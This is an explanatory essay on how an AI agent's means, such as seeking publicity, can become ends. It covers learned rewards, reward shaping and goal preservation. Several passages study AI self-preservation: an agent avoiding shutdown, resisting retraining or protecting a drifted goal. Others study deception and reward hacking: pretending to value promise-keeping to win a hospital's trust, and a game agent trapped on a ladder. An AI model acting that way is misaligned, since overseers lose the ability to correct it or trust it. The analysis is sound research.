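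Under the theorem, a small amount of conflation may not be ruinous in a given environment. With a reward of 20 for a filled drive, the agent still fills drives if β is 0.05. If the reward were 200, the safe limit on β would fall to about 0.015. The danger therefore grows with the importance of the final goal, because a small fraction of a very large value can still outweigh the true disadvantage of the means.

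### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

Few designers would deliberately mix reward and value in this way. But many now fit the reward function to people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Marklund and colleagues argue that this can produce the same error, as when Alice's assistant concludes from one choice that she enjoys vegetables.

In the usual method, people compare two short clips of an agent at work. The method uses the formula that makers of language models apply to raters' choices, with the total reward within each clip in place of the reward for an answer. But people also consider what will probably happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone comparing clips of chess games. They may often choose the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, though all they want is to win.

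Suppose a coordinator at the blood service compares two clips that both begin with ordinary work. In one, a reporter calls and the agent moves on to publicity. In the other, ordinary work continues. The coordinator prefers the first clip because publicity leads to a filled blood drive, and the strength of this preference reflects the difference in value, 18.6. The method doesn't account for what happens after the clip, so it attributes the whole preference to the reward for being in publicity. It therefore sets that reward 18.6 higher than the reward for ordinary work, when it is actually 1 lower.

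Their second theorem proves that this happens in general. If people make unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. The third theorem applies this to the three-state example and shows that the agent always ends up with −1 a step, provided the final reward is above a low threshold. The threshold is about 1.01 for the recruiting agent, and it would be about 2.3 even if ordinary work lasted only two steps on average.

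No real data set could establish a difference of exactly 18.6, because the coordinator would then choose the other clip only about once in a hundred million comparisons. But even a small error can make the agent stay. If the learned rewards for ordinary work and a filled drive were correct, and the coordinator preferred publicity in just 55% of comparisons, publicity would get a learned reward of about 0.2, which is enough. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, though their second theorem covers only single steps.

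Some evidence suggests that real people choose this way. When Paul Christiano and his colleagues popularised the method in 2017, they found that their learned rewards reflected rewards that people expected later. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared several explanations of people's choices between clips, and found that changes in value explained part of what the rewards within the clips did not. Mark Ho and his colleagues found in 2015 that people who give an agent feedback often judge an action against the best available one, a measure that also differs from the action's immediate reward.

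An agent could acquire a terminal goal of recognition through the same mistake. Suppose the coordinators prefer clips in which the newspaper credits the agent by name, because donors respond better to a name they know. If the learned reward distinguishes these clips from ones that credit only the blood service, it will reward the agent for being credited, even if the coordinators don't care about the credit itself. This differs from the flattery that ratings can produce, in which the agent learns to win the approval of the people giving the ratings.

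### When the error does serious harm

Marklund and colleagues think two features of the three-state example make this kind of error especially harmful. First, the agent cannot often return to the states with high reward. The recruiting agent, for instance, has to go back to ordinary work after every filled drive. Second, the agent can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but a reward well below average, such as publicity.

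Changing either feature would make the error less harmful. If ordinary work lasted only one step, the cycle would earn 21 in three steps, or 7 a step, even with the proxy that gives publicity a reward of 1, so the agent would go on filling drives. If newspapers refused to interview the agent twice in a row, it would have to move on after each interview. And if publicity were pleasant for everyone and had no drawbacks, seeking it repeatedly would waste an opportunity but do little direct harm.

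Both features occur in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key and complete the level, which ends the game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and his colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward learned from people. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a separate error, a learned reward for almost catching him.

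They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients face a thought that triggers their compulsion and delay acting on it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. If trainers learned the reward from choices between transcripts of professional sessions, the AI would probably get some reward for each short delay. A cured patient would leave and provide no more reward, so the AI's best policy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The company could fix this once it noticed, but the AI might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

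Their last example concerns an agent that people want to shut down. Those people value steps towards shutdown, so a learned reward may also reward the agent for taking them. The agent can't take any more steps once it shuts down, so it may get more reward by staying on and repeating them. In the usual argument that agents will resist shutdown, survival is a means to other goals, whereas this agent avoids shutdown because it is rewarded for steps towards it.

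The games are the only real systems among these examples; the therapist and the shutdown case are thought experiments. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and that a general one has yet to be found. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of the true reward and value. The theorems concern an agent that finds the best policy for its proxy, but a real recruiting agent might never discover that it could stay in publicity, or might keep filling drives out of habit.

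Rewarding a means is not always a mistake. Researchers who simulate the evolution of reward functions have found that the evolved functions often reward instrumental goals, because doing so speeds up learning. Biologists often explain the human desires for food and play in a similar way, since both affect reproduction only indirectly. If Byrnes is right that people have an innate drive for approval, that drive could be another example.

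### Paying for progress and taking the payment back

Designers who write a reward by hand can encourage a useful step without giving the agent a reason to stay there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising that state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives its normal reward plus a bonus of

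F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it reaches a more promising state and loses the gain when it leaves.

In the recruiting example there is no discounting, so γ is 1. Suppose the designer gives publicity a potential of 2 and the other states a potential of 0. The agent gets 2 for entering publicity and loses 2 for leaving, while staying brings no bonus. The earlier proxy, which raised the reward for publicity from −1 to 1, amounted to a bonus of 2 for every step spent there. Over 102 steps, the two bonuses compare as follows:

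| What the agent does | True reward | With a bonus of 2 for every step in publicity | With a bonus of 2 on entering, taken back on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes an average cycle | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| Stays in publicity, having already entered it | −102 | 102 | −102 |

The bonus based on potential leaves both totals as they were, so the agent no longer has a reason to stay.

This works for any potential, because the bonuses largely cancel. *Calculus on MDPs*, a 2022 paper on the mathematics of such changes to reward, gives the sum over T steps, with each bonus discounted as usual:

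total bonus = γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the agent's starting state and sₜ is its final state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term approaches zero over an endless run if γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then receives the same total added reward, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

Sometimes the cancellation is visible only over many steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in publicity gets 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 at each step. Over an endless run, these discounted losses add up to −2, the same amount the agent would lose by leaving at once. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common claim that a loop earns no bonus at all. Individual steps in a loop can earn a bonus, but no policy can increase its total by repeating the loop.

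*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that any state in which the task ends must have a potential of 0. Otherwise the recruiting agent could enter the publicity state just before the campaign closed, take the true penalty of 1 and keep the bonus of 2.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe in every environment. A bonus for each step spent on publicity might do no harm where ordinary work is short, but the designer has to know in advance that it is short.

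Their result explains an early failure. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their description, quoted in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

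The slides include a simplified version in which every step earns −1 and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever, while it can earn the 100 for reaching the goal only once. If a step back also loses an extra 3, the pair earns −2, the same as without the extra rewards, so the agent no longer gains by riding in circles. Similarly, if a recruiting agent rewarded for gaining followers lost that reward whenever a follower left, it could not gain by repeatedly losing people and winning them back.

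Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given a potential-based bonus learns in the same way as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its estimates of value. So if a designer uses the potential to express a belief that publicity is promising, the agent starts with that belief as a guess, which experience can correct. If the designer instead makes publicity part of the reward itself, the agent has no way to find out that the belief is wrong.

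### What remains unsolved for learned rewards

To use this remedy, the designer must know which part of the reward is a bonus. But when the reward is learned from people's choices, nobody has marked how much of their preference for publicity comes from expecting it to bring in donors.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a method that assumes people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value they expect after it. The method learns these two parts together, as separate estimates. The researchers prove that, under two assumptions about how short-term and long-term preferences fit together, if a person's judgments are explained this way, the reward part always matches what the person wants in the long run, even if the person's expectations are wrong.

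They tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, so the two often chose different clips. The method recovered roughly the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

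An error of that size might still be too large for the recruiting agent. Its true rewards span 21 points, so a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about 2.1 points, and overrating publicity by 1.2 is enough to trap it. More comparisons would reduce the error, and some errors would be in the harmless direction. But in the grid experiment, learning became much slower when Marklund and Van Roy increased the simulated person's expectations relative to the rewards. The recruiting agent has this problem too, because publicity loses it 1 point but has a value of 18.6.

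It can help to choose two clips that end in the same state, because their expected futures are then the same and cancel out. For example, the blood service could show one clip with ordinary work, publicity and a filled drive, and another with two steps of publicity and a filled drive. A coordinator who preferred the first would reveal that publicity is a drawback. Matching the end states sped up learning in the grid, but in a real campaign it is hard to find two situations with exactly the same future.

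Researchers also disagree about how people choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best step available. The usual method then learns the advantage of an action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. For an agent in publicity, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −1.19, so treating advantage as reward does no harm. The advantage equals the reward the agent would get if the designer used the true value function as the potential.

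This is more reassuring than the theorems about conflation, but it depends on learning the advantages accurately. Knox and colleagues show that errors can create loops that seem to earn reward, for example when the estimated advantage of staying in publicity is slightly above 0. They prefer that the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step, without adding the estimates up over time. Marklund and Van Roy object that inferring a person's goals from advantages requires the person to have correct beliefs. If a coordinator wrongly thinks that radio interviews bring in donors, an agent that knows better may conclude that the blood service wants radio interviews for their own sake.

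The difference between choosing the best next step and adding up rewards also matters for language models. Knox and colleagues note that developers often train a chatbot as if each reply stood alone, which means using a discount factor of 0. Such an agent cannot gain by waiting in a promising state. Even if the recruiting agent's reward were pure value, an agent looking one step ahead would leave publicity, worth 18.6, for a filled drive, worth 19.8. The trap appears when the agent adds up these values over a long task, so a reward that worked well for single replies could fail when developers train an agent with it over hundreds of steps.

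People often see only part of what an agent does. Separating goals from beliefs would not solve this problem, and Marklund and Van Roy do not address it. A coordinator may see the newspaper articles but not the phone calls to donors. Even a perfect account of how she weighs the present against the future would then describe only her preferences about articles. An agent trained on those preferences could learn to produce impressive coverage, whatever happened to the donors.

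## Whether an agent would keep its means from becoming ends

People who train an agent may not notice that it has begun to pursue publicity for its own sake. An agent that can examine its own goals might notice, and might have a reason to prevent the change. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where an AI's sub-goal replaces the goal it was supposed to serve. Promotion is a slightly wider term, because it also covers cases where the sub-goal becomes an end alongside the original goal.

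His safeguard was a "cleanly causal" goal system, in which only the top goal is desirable in itself. Everything else is desirable only to the extent that the agent predicts it will lead to that goal. Suppose the agent that recruits blood donors counts each donor as 1 and expects an interview to bring in 20 donors with probability 0.5. The interview is then worth 10. Its value drops to 0 as soon as the agent expects no donors from it, because interviews have no separate score. But the agent has to keep recalculating long chains of predictions, which Herd and colleagues thought could make it impossibly slow.

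A LessWrong entry on the term equates it with "goal displacement". Contributors to the site distinguish a fault in the agent from a mistake by the designer. In the first case, the designer supplies the right goal but the agent's goals later shift, as when someone who wanted money for a better life becomes a workaholic who takes little pleasure in what money can buy. In the second, the agent pursues the goal it was given, but the designer wanted that goal only as a means to something else. For example, a manager who pays a bonus for each software bug found and fixed may discover that her staff are creating easy bugs to fix. Yudkowsky's design could prevent the agent's fault but not the designer's mistake, because the mistake is in the top goal itself.

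The same entry claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not allow its goals to change. If that is right, advanced agents would keep their means from becoming ends without being specially designed to.

### Why an agent would resist a new goal

The argument for this claim goes back to Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk in which he considers agents that can change their own software. Suppose the recruiting agent could replace its goal of finding donors with the goal of becoming famous. It predicts that it will recruit 300 donors next month if it keeps its present goal, but only 100 if it switches, though it would then be widely known. It judges these two futures by its present goal, the only standard it has, so it prefers the one with 300 donors and keeps that goal. After switching, it would value its fame highly, but it makes the decision before it switches.

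More generally, let U be the agent's present utility function. If the agent keeps U, it will choose the behaviour a that U ranks highest. If it adopts another function, it will choose some other behaviour b. By definition,

U(a) ≥ U(b)

so switching cannot look better to the agent than staying as it is. A change of goal also affects everything the agent does afterwards, which makes it worse than most single mistakes. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

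Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals. The recruiting agent should therefore be willing to give up publicity once it stops bringing in donors, but unwilling to start valuing publicity for its own sake. He thinks that for a program that can copy itself, keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because any copy with the same goal can pursue it.

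By this argument, the agent has a reason to protect whatever goal it has when it becomes able to reason this way. If training has already taught the recruiting agent to want fame, the same comparison gives it a reason to resist a designer who tries to restore the goal of finding donors. If a means becomes an end early in training, the change could therefore be harder to undo than to prevent.

An agent may also seem to have abandoned its goal when its designers misunderstood that goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that stores the number of games it has won. If its utility function is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that such an agent wanted a high number all along.

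### What the argument takes for granted

An agent can resist a change to its goals only if it predicts the change. The maze agent that hoarded keys had no model of its own training, so it could not resist when training made keys attractive. Even an agent with a good model will sometimes be wrong. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) points out that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore still change it by accident. For instance, the recruiting agent might practise thousands of interviews to get better at them and come to value interviews for their own sake.

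A slow change is easier to miss. Suppose each week of practice makes the agent value publicity slightly more, a loss equal to half a donor under its present goal, while checking for the change would lose it a whole donor. If the agent looks only one week ahead, it will never check, and each week it will judge by a goal that has already shifted a little. If it looked a year ahead, it could add up the losses and prevent them.

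The agent also has to know what its goal is. Omohundro accepts that designers may at first bury an agent's goals in a complicated algorithm. He expects an agent that can reason about its future to work out what they are, so it can pass them on accurately to later versions of itself. But working them out could itself turn a means into an end. An agent that cannot read its goals directly may have to infer them from what it has done. If its records are full of interviews, it may conclude that it wants to be well known and then protect that goal. Bostrom suggests that people may let their final goals drift because they do not know exactly what those goals are.

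The third assumption is that the agent has a single, explicit utility function. Omohundro thinks self-improving agents will move towards one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such weaknesses behaves as if it maximises expected utility. However, an agent can behave this way without containing a utility function that it could find and protect. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest language models had very few circular preferences, but the utility functions they fitted describe the models' answers and are not parts of the models themselves.

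Current systems often fail to meet these conditions. When developers train an agent by reward, the reward function usually stays in their software, and the agent has only a policy and perhaps some stored values. A language model can discuss how retraining might change it, but it normally cannot inspect or edit its own weights. An agent with a personality file may be able to edit the file, as the one that attacked Shambaugh could, but it will not necessarily protect the file's contents.

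Dennis adds that even capable agents may not always choose the action with the highest expected utility. An agent with little time may accept an option that is good enough. If the recruiting agent needs only 30 donors, and expects 35 with its present goal and 31 with a new one, it has no reason to prefer the present goal. In some branches of AI, an agent's goal is a state it either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips. Such an agent might not resist a new goal once it had reached the old one.

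These points weaken the claim that a clever agent will never change its goals. They don't weaken Omohundro's comparison for an agent that can foresee a change and expects it to hinder its present goal.

### Could an agent revise its final goal?

Dennis was replying to *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), in which the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous agent must be able to choose its ends as well as its means. He places values above goals, so an agent can use its values to interpret or replace a goal. He also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could not rethink what it meant by "paper clip", for instance by considering what paper clips are for.

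If Totschnig is right, a means that has become an end need not remain one. A recruiting agent that had come to want fame for its own sake could ask why fame was worth having and, finding no good answer, return to recruiting donors. But it could also decide that its values supported being famous and keep pursuing fame.

Dennis agrees that such a rigid superintelligence is hard to imagine, but she is not convinced that this makes it impossible. She describes an agent with several levels of utility functions. It might make paper clips because they serve humanity, then switch to another product once the world had enough of them. Totschnig would probably object that the top-level function still could not change. Dennis replies that philosophers have not settled what autonomy means, and that many people would call this agent fully autonomous.

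Defenders of the goal-preservation argument can accept her example. If the agent stops making paper clips whenever they no longer serve humanity, then making them was only an instrumental goal. The disagreement is about the top level, where Totschnig's argument requires values that can change an agent's goals without being fixed goals themselves. It is unclear how to build an agent with such values. Dennis notes that existing systems generally use values to limit the decisions an agent makes in pursuit of its goals, as when a program vetoes an autonomous weapon's choice of target. She sees no reason in principle why values could not also lead an agent to adopt new goals.

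### Changing a goal to earn trust

An agent's present goal may also give it a good reason to adopt a new one. The inequality U(a) ≥ U(b) assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through what the agent does. If people can see the goal, they may treat the agent differently because of it.

Suppose a hospital offers the recruiting agent its mailing list on condition that the agent writes to each patient only once. One letter each would bring 40 donors, and a second letter would bring 10 more. An agent that cares only about donors would send the second letter once it had the list. The hospital can inspect the agent's program and foresees this, so it refuses to hand over the list.

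Now suppose the agent changes its utility function so that it loses 20 points whenever it breaks a promise. Sending the second letter would then give it 50 − 20 = 30 points, less than the 40 it would get for keeping its promise. The hospital can see that the agent will keep its word, so it hands over the list.

| What the agent does | What the hospital does | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to value only donors | Refuses to share the list | 0 |
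| Comes to value keeping promises | Shares the list | 40 |
| Successfully pretends to value keeping promises | Shares the list | 50 |

A real change would bring in many more donors, the agent's original goal, than no change. Pretending to change would bring in even more if it worked. But if the hospital refuses whenever it detects a pretence, pretending is better than a real change only if its chance of success is above 80%.

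Miller and colleagues, who develop this kind of case, give three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent would want to change its utility function: the change must bring a better result by the old function, the agent must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. A good reputation can sometimes achieve the same result without a change of goal, if the agent expects enough future deals with the same people. But an agent that can change its goals has less to lose from breaking its word, because it could win back trust later by changing them.

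In the mailing list example, the agent first keeps promises to gain acceptance, then deliberately makes keeping them a goal in itself. The hospital's conditions for accepting the agent determine what it comes to value. Different partners could produce different goals, since a forum moderator might insist that the agent care about the forum, and a newspaper that it care about accuracy. Miller and colleagues tell a story about an AI that wants only paper clips. It adopts its programmers' wishes as a second goal so that they won't switch it off, and later adds the welfare of humanity. Miller and colleagues also argue that in fierce competition among many such agents, each might give up almost all of its original goal in exchange for better treatment by the others.

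A series of such bargains can turn an agent against its original goal. Suppose an agent that wants paper clips forms an alliance by agreeing to value thumbtacks equally. A powerful third party then demands that it love thumbtacks and hate paper clips. The agent may accept because the deal brings enough extra thumbtacks to be worthwhile under its new, mixed goal. Each change was reasonable given the agent's goal at the time, but the agent now works against the goal it started with. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could protect itself when it makes the first change by also adopting a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

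An agent could acquire a terminal concern for its good reputation in the same way. People might prefer to deal with such an agent because this concern would outlast the campaign. But the agent could still lie if it expected not to be caught, so a careful partner would ask it to value honesty. Few partners would ask it to value fame, because an agent that wants to be talked about might welcome a scandal. Bargains like these seem more likely to produce promise-keeping, or a concern for particular people's approval, than a wish for fame.

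This route works only if others can verify the change. A sentence in a language agent's instructions is easy to read, but the underlying model may not follow it, and nobody can yet read goals reliably from a large neural network. Miller and colleagues rely on game theory and imagined cases, so their work cannot show how often real agents would make such bargains.

Bostrom lists this among several exceptions to goal-content integrity. An agent might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about them. It may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or discard part of a complicated utility function because storing it takes too many resources.

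### When extra rewards help a limited agent

So far, the agent has judged each new goal by how well it would serve the old one. But an agent with limited abilities may pursue its main goal badly, and could do better if some of the means were rewarding too. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this with simulated animals. They measured each animal's success by how much it ate, but allowed it to learn from rewards for other things. They searched for the reward function that led to the most eating.

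The animals lived in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, divided by barriers into four areas. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. An animal became hungry again one step after eating. After drinking, it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and it could not eat while thirsty. Water therefore mattered only as a means to food. Each animal lived for 75,000 steps and had to learn where the food and water were.

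Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which depended only on whether the animal was hungry or thirsty. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on food alone penalised hungry animals for also being thirsty. An extra penalty of 0.04 per step worked best. Some functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the animals did not eat often enough.

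In a second experiment, the food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly less unpleasant than other states in which the animal was hungry. The animals therefore practised on empty boxes and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes at that point.

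A later experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, produced the largest difference. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Each time it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned its moves using a learned model of the world, but the model wrongly predicted food where the bird had found it before. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate about 61. Birds with the best reward function, which gave most of its weight to actions they had not tried recently, ate about 409.

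Success was measured only by eating, but birds rewarded only for eating did worse than birds that moved at random. The extra reward kept the birds exploring when their faulty model would have kept them in one place. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best to maximise its number of descendants directly, while a creature without that understanding benefits from valuing intermediate actions such as eating.

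A potential-based bonus could not have produced the same result in the worm experiment, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The bird's model was faulty, so it needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour.

None of these animals turned a means into an end by itself. The researchers chose the reward function, much as evolution is supposed to have shaped ours. The LessWrong entry explains the human desire for social status in this way. If that is right, people can want status for its own sake without first wanting it as a means.

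The experiments suggest that some reward for being noticed might help the recruiting agent if it rarely finds a donor or has a poor model of how people respond. But the right amount could be hard to find, because even a modest reward for publicity can trap an agent that optimises well. Singh and colleagues avoided bad rewards by testing thousands of alternatives in simulation, but a blood service cannot run 3,240 real campaigns to do the same. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes computing the best reward as a big challenge, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still finds characteristic failures in existing rewards of this type.

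Limited ability also does not always require a new terminal goal. Suppose the recruiting agent loses 1 donor a day by checking whether publicity still works, and 10 on any day it seeks publicity that doesn't work. If publicity fails on fewer than one day in ten, the agent loses fewer donors on average by not checking. But it can follow "seek publicity" as a rule of thumb and drop the rule if somebody tells it, without any loss of donors, that publicity has stopped working. If it had made publicity an end, it would ignore the news. A rule of thumb therefore serves the original goal better, provided that the agent can understand such news, which the simulated animals could not.

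### Mill and Allport on motives that outlast their purpose

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described how people undergo this kind of change, coming to want money, power and fame for their own sake. Money is useful only for what it buys, but many people want to have it more than they want to spend it. Fame helps people get many other things they want, and Mill thought they want fame itself so strongly because they come to associate it with those other desires.

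He wrote that power and fame, unlike money, seem to bring some immediate pleasure. On his account, a person may therefore enjoy being admired from the start and come to want admiration much more after finding it useful. This fits the evidence on approval better than a theory in which people first want approval purely as a means or purely as an end.

Mill did not think this kind of change was generally a mistake. He was trying to explain how people could want virtue for its own sake if happiness was the only ultimate end. He answered that things people first want as means to happiness can become parts of it, and that life would have few sources of happiness otherwise. But he thought a love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to others, whereas a love of virtue makes them useful to others.

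Mill's explanation relies on pleasure, so it may not apply to machines. An agent can acquire a high stored value for attention without anything like enjoyment. Mill could defend a person's love of music by saying that it makes their life better, but it's unclear whether an agent with no feelings gains anything from having more ends.

In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport made the related argument that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can continue without them. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. A retired sailor may long for the sea, though he first went there only to earn a living. A good craftsman whose standards were formed partly by praise may still insist on careful work when neither praise nor his income depends on it.

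It is hard to show that such a motive is independent. The sailor might miss his youth or his friends, and the craftsman might be avoiding shame. Association alone does not easily explain why the motive lasts, since a learned reward normally fades once the original reward stops following it. By contrast, Singh and colleagues note that animals continue to find exploration rewarding even when no such reward follows. A learned motive would last in a machine only if something else maintained it, for example if developers switched learning off or the agent added the motive to its written goals.

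Whether a promotion is an error therefore depends on the standard. It is usually a loss by the original goal, but it can be a gain if the agent is too limited to pursue that goal directly or if others trust the agent more after the change. The designer may be pleased or alarmed, depending on the new goal. An agent that now wants fame for its own sake will judge the change by the fame it brings, so it won't consider the change an error.

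### Features to manage or faults to remove

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that designers should expect AI systems to have instrumental goals, and should manage those goals rather than hope to eliminate them like software bugs. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of its own nature, but a bed gets its purpose from its maker, since its wood has no natural tendency to support sleepers. Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed because people impose ends on them through design, training and use.

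Once someone has imposed an end, some conditions become necessary for reaching it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If someone wants to build a house, for example, they need materials and must arrange them suitably. Fourie applies this to an AI system that pursues an end for a long time in an environment with limited resources. Acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. Different people can also impose different ends on the same system, for instance during training and in use, and these ends may combine in unexpected ways.

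Fourie also allows for accidents. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man goes to the market for another purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Both men had reasons to be there, but neither had planned the meeting. Similarly, a system's training, a user's request and the surrounding software may together produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. Fourie concludes that designers can't predict all such combinations and should instead shape the system's ends and environment to keep the results acceptable.

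The best objection to Fourie comes from his own suggestion that designers might shorten the system's planning horizon to make acquiring resources and self-preservation less necessary. This could remove some instrumental goals entirely. The recruiting agent, for example, had a reason to seek an audience in a ten-day campaign but none in a five-day one. If a technical change can remove the goal, at least some instrumental goals are not permanent features of such systems. Fourie could reply that the designer has changed the conditions that made the goal useful, not the goal itself, and that this is what he means by management. In that case, much of the distinction between managing and eliminating a goal is a matter of wording.

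The word "necessity" also suits some means better than others. Building a house requires materials of some kind, but the recruiting agent can often find donors without being known. Publicity may be the easiest of several options, and a designer could stop the agent from seeking publicity by making another option easier.

Fourie's account is less useful when an agent has turned a means into an end. Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent seeks publicity while publicity brings in donors, but not why the agent continues after the donors stop coming. The continued pursuit could count as an accident of training, but the blood service could no longer manage it by making publicity less useful for recruiting. The service would have to block or penalise publicity directly, or retrain the agent, and a capable agent might resist retraining.
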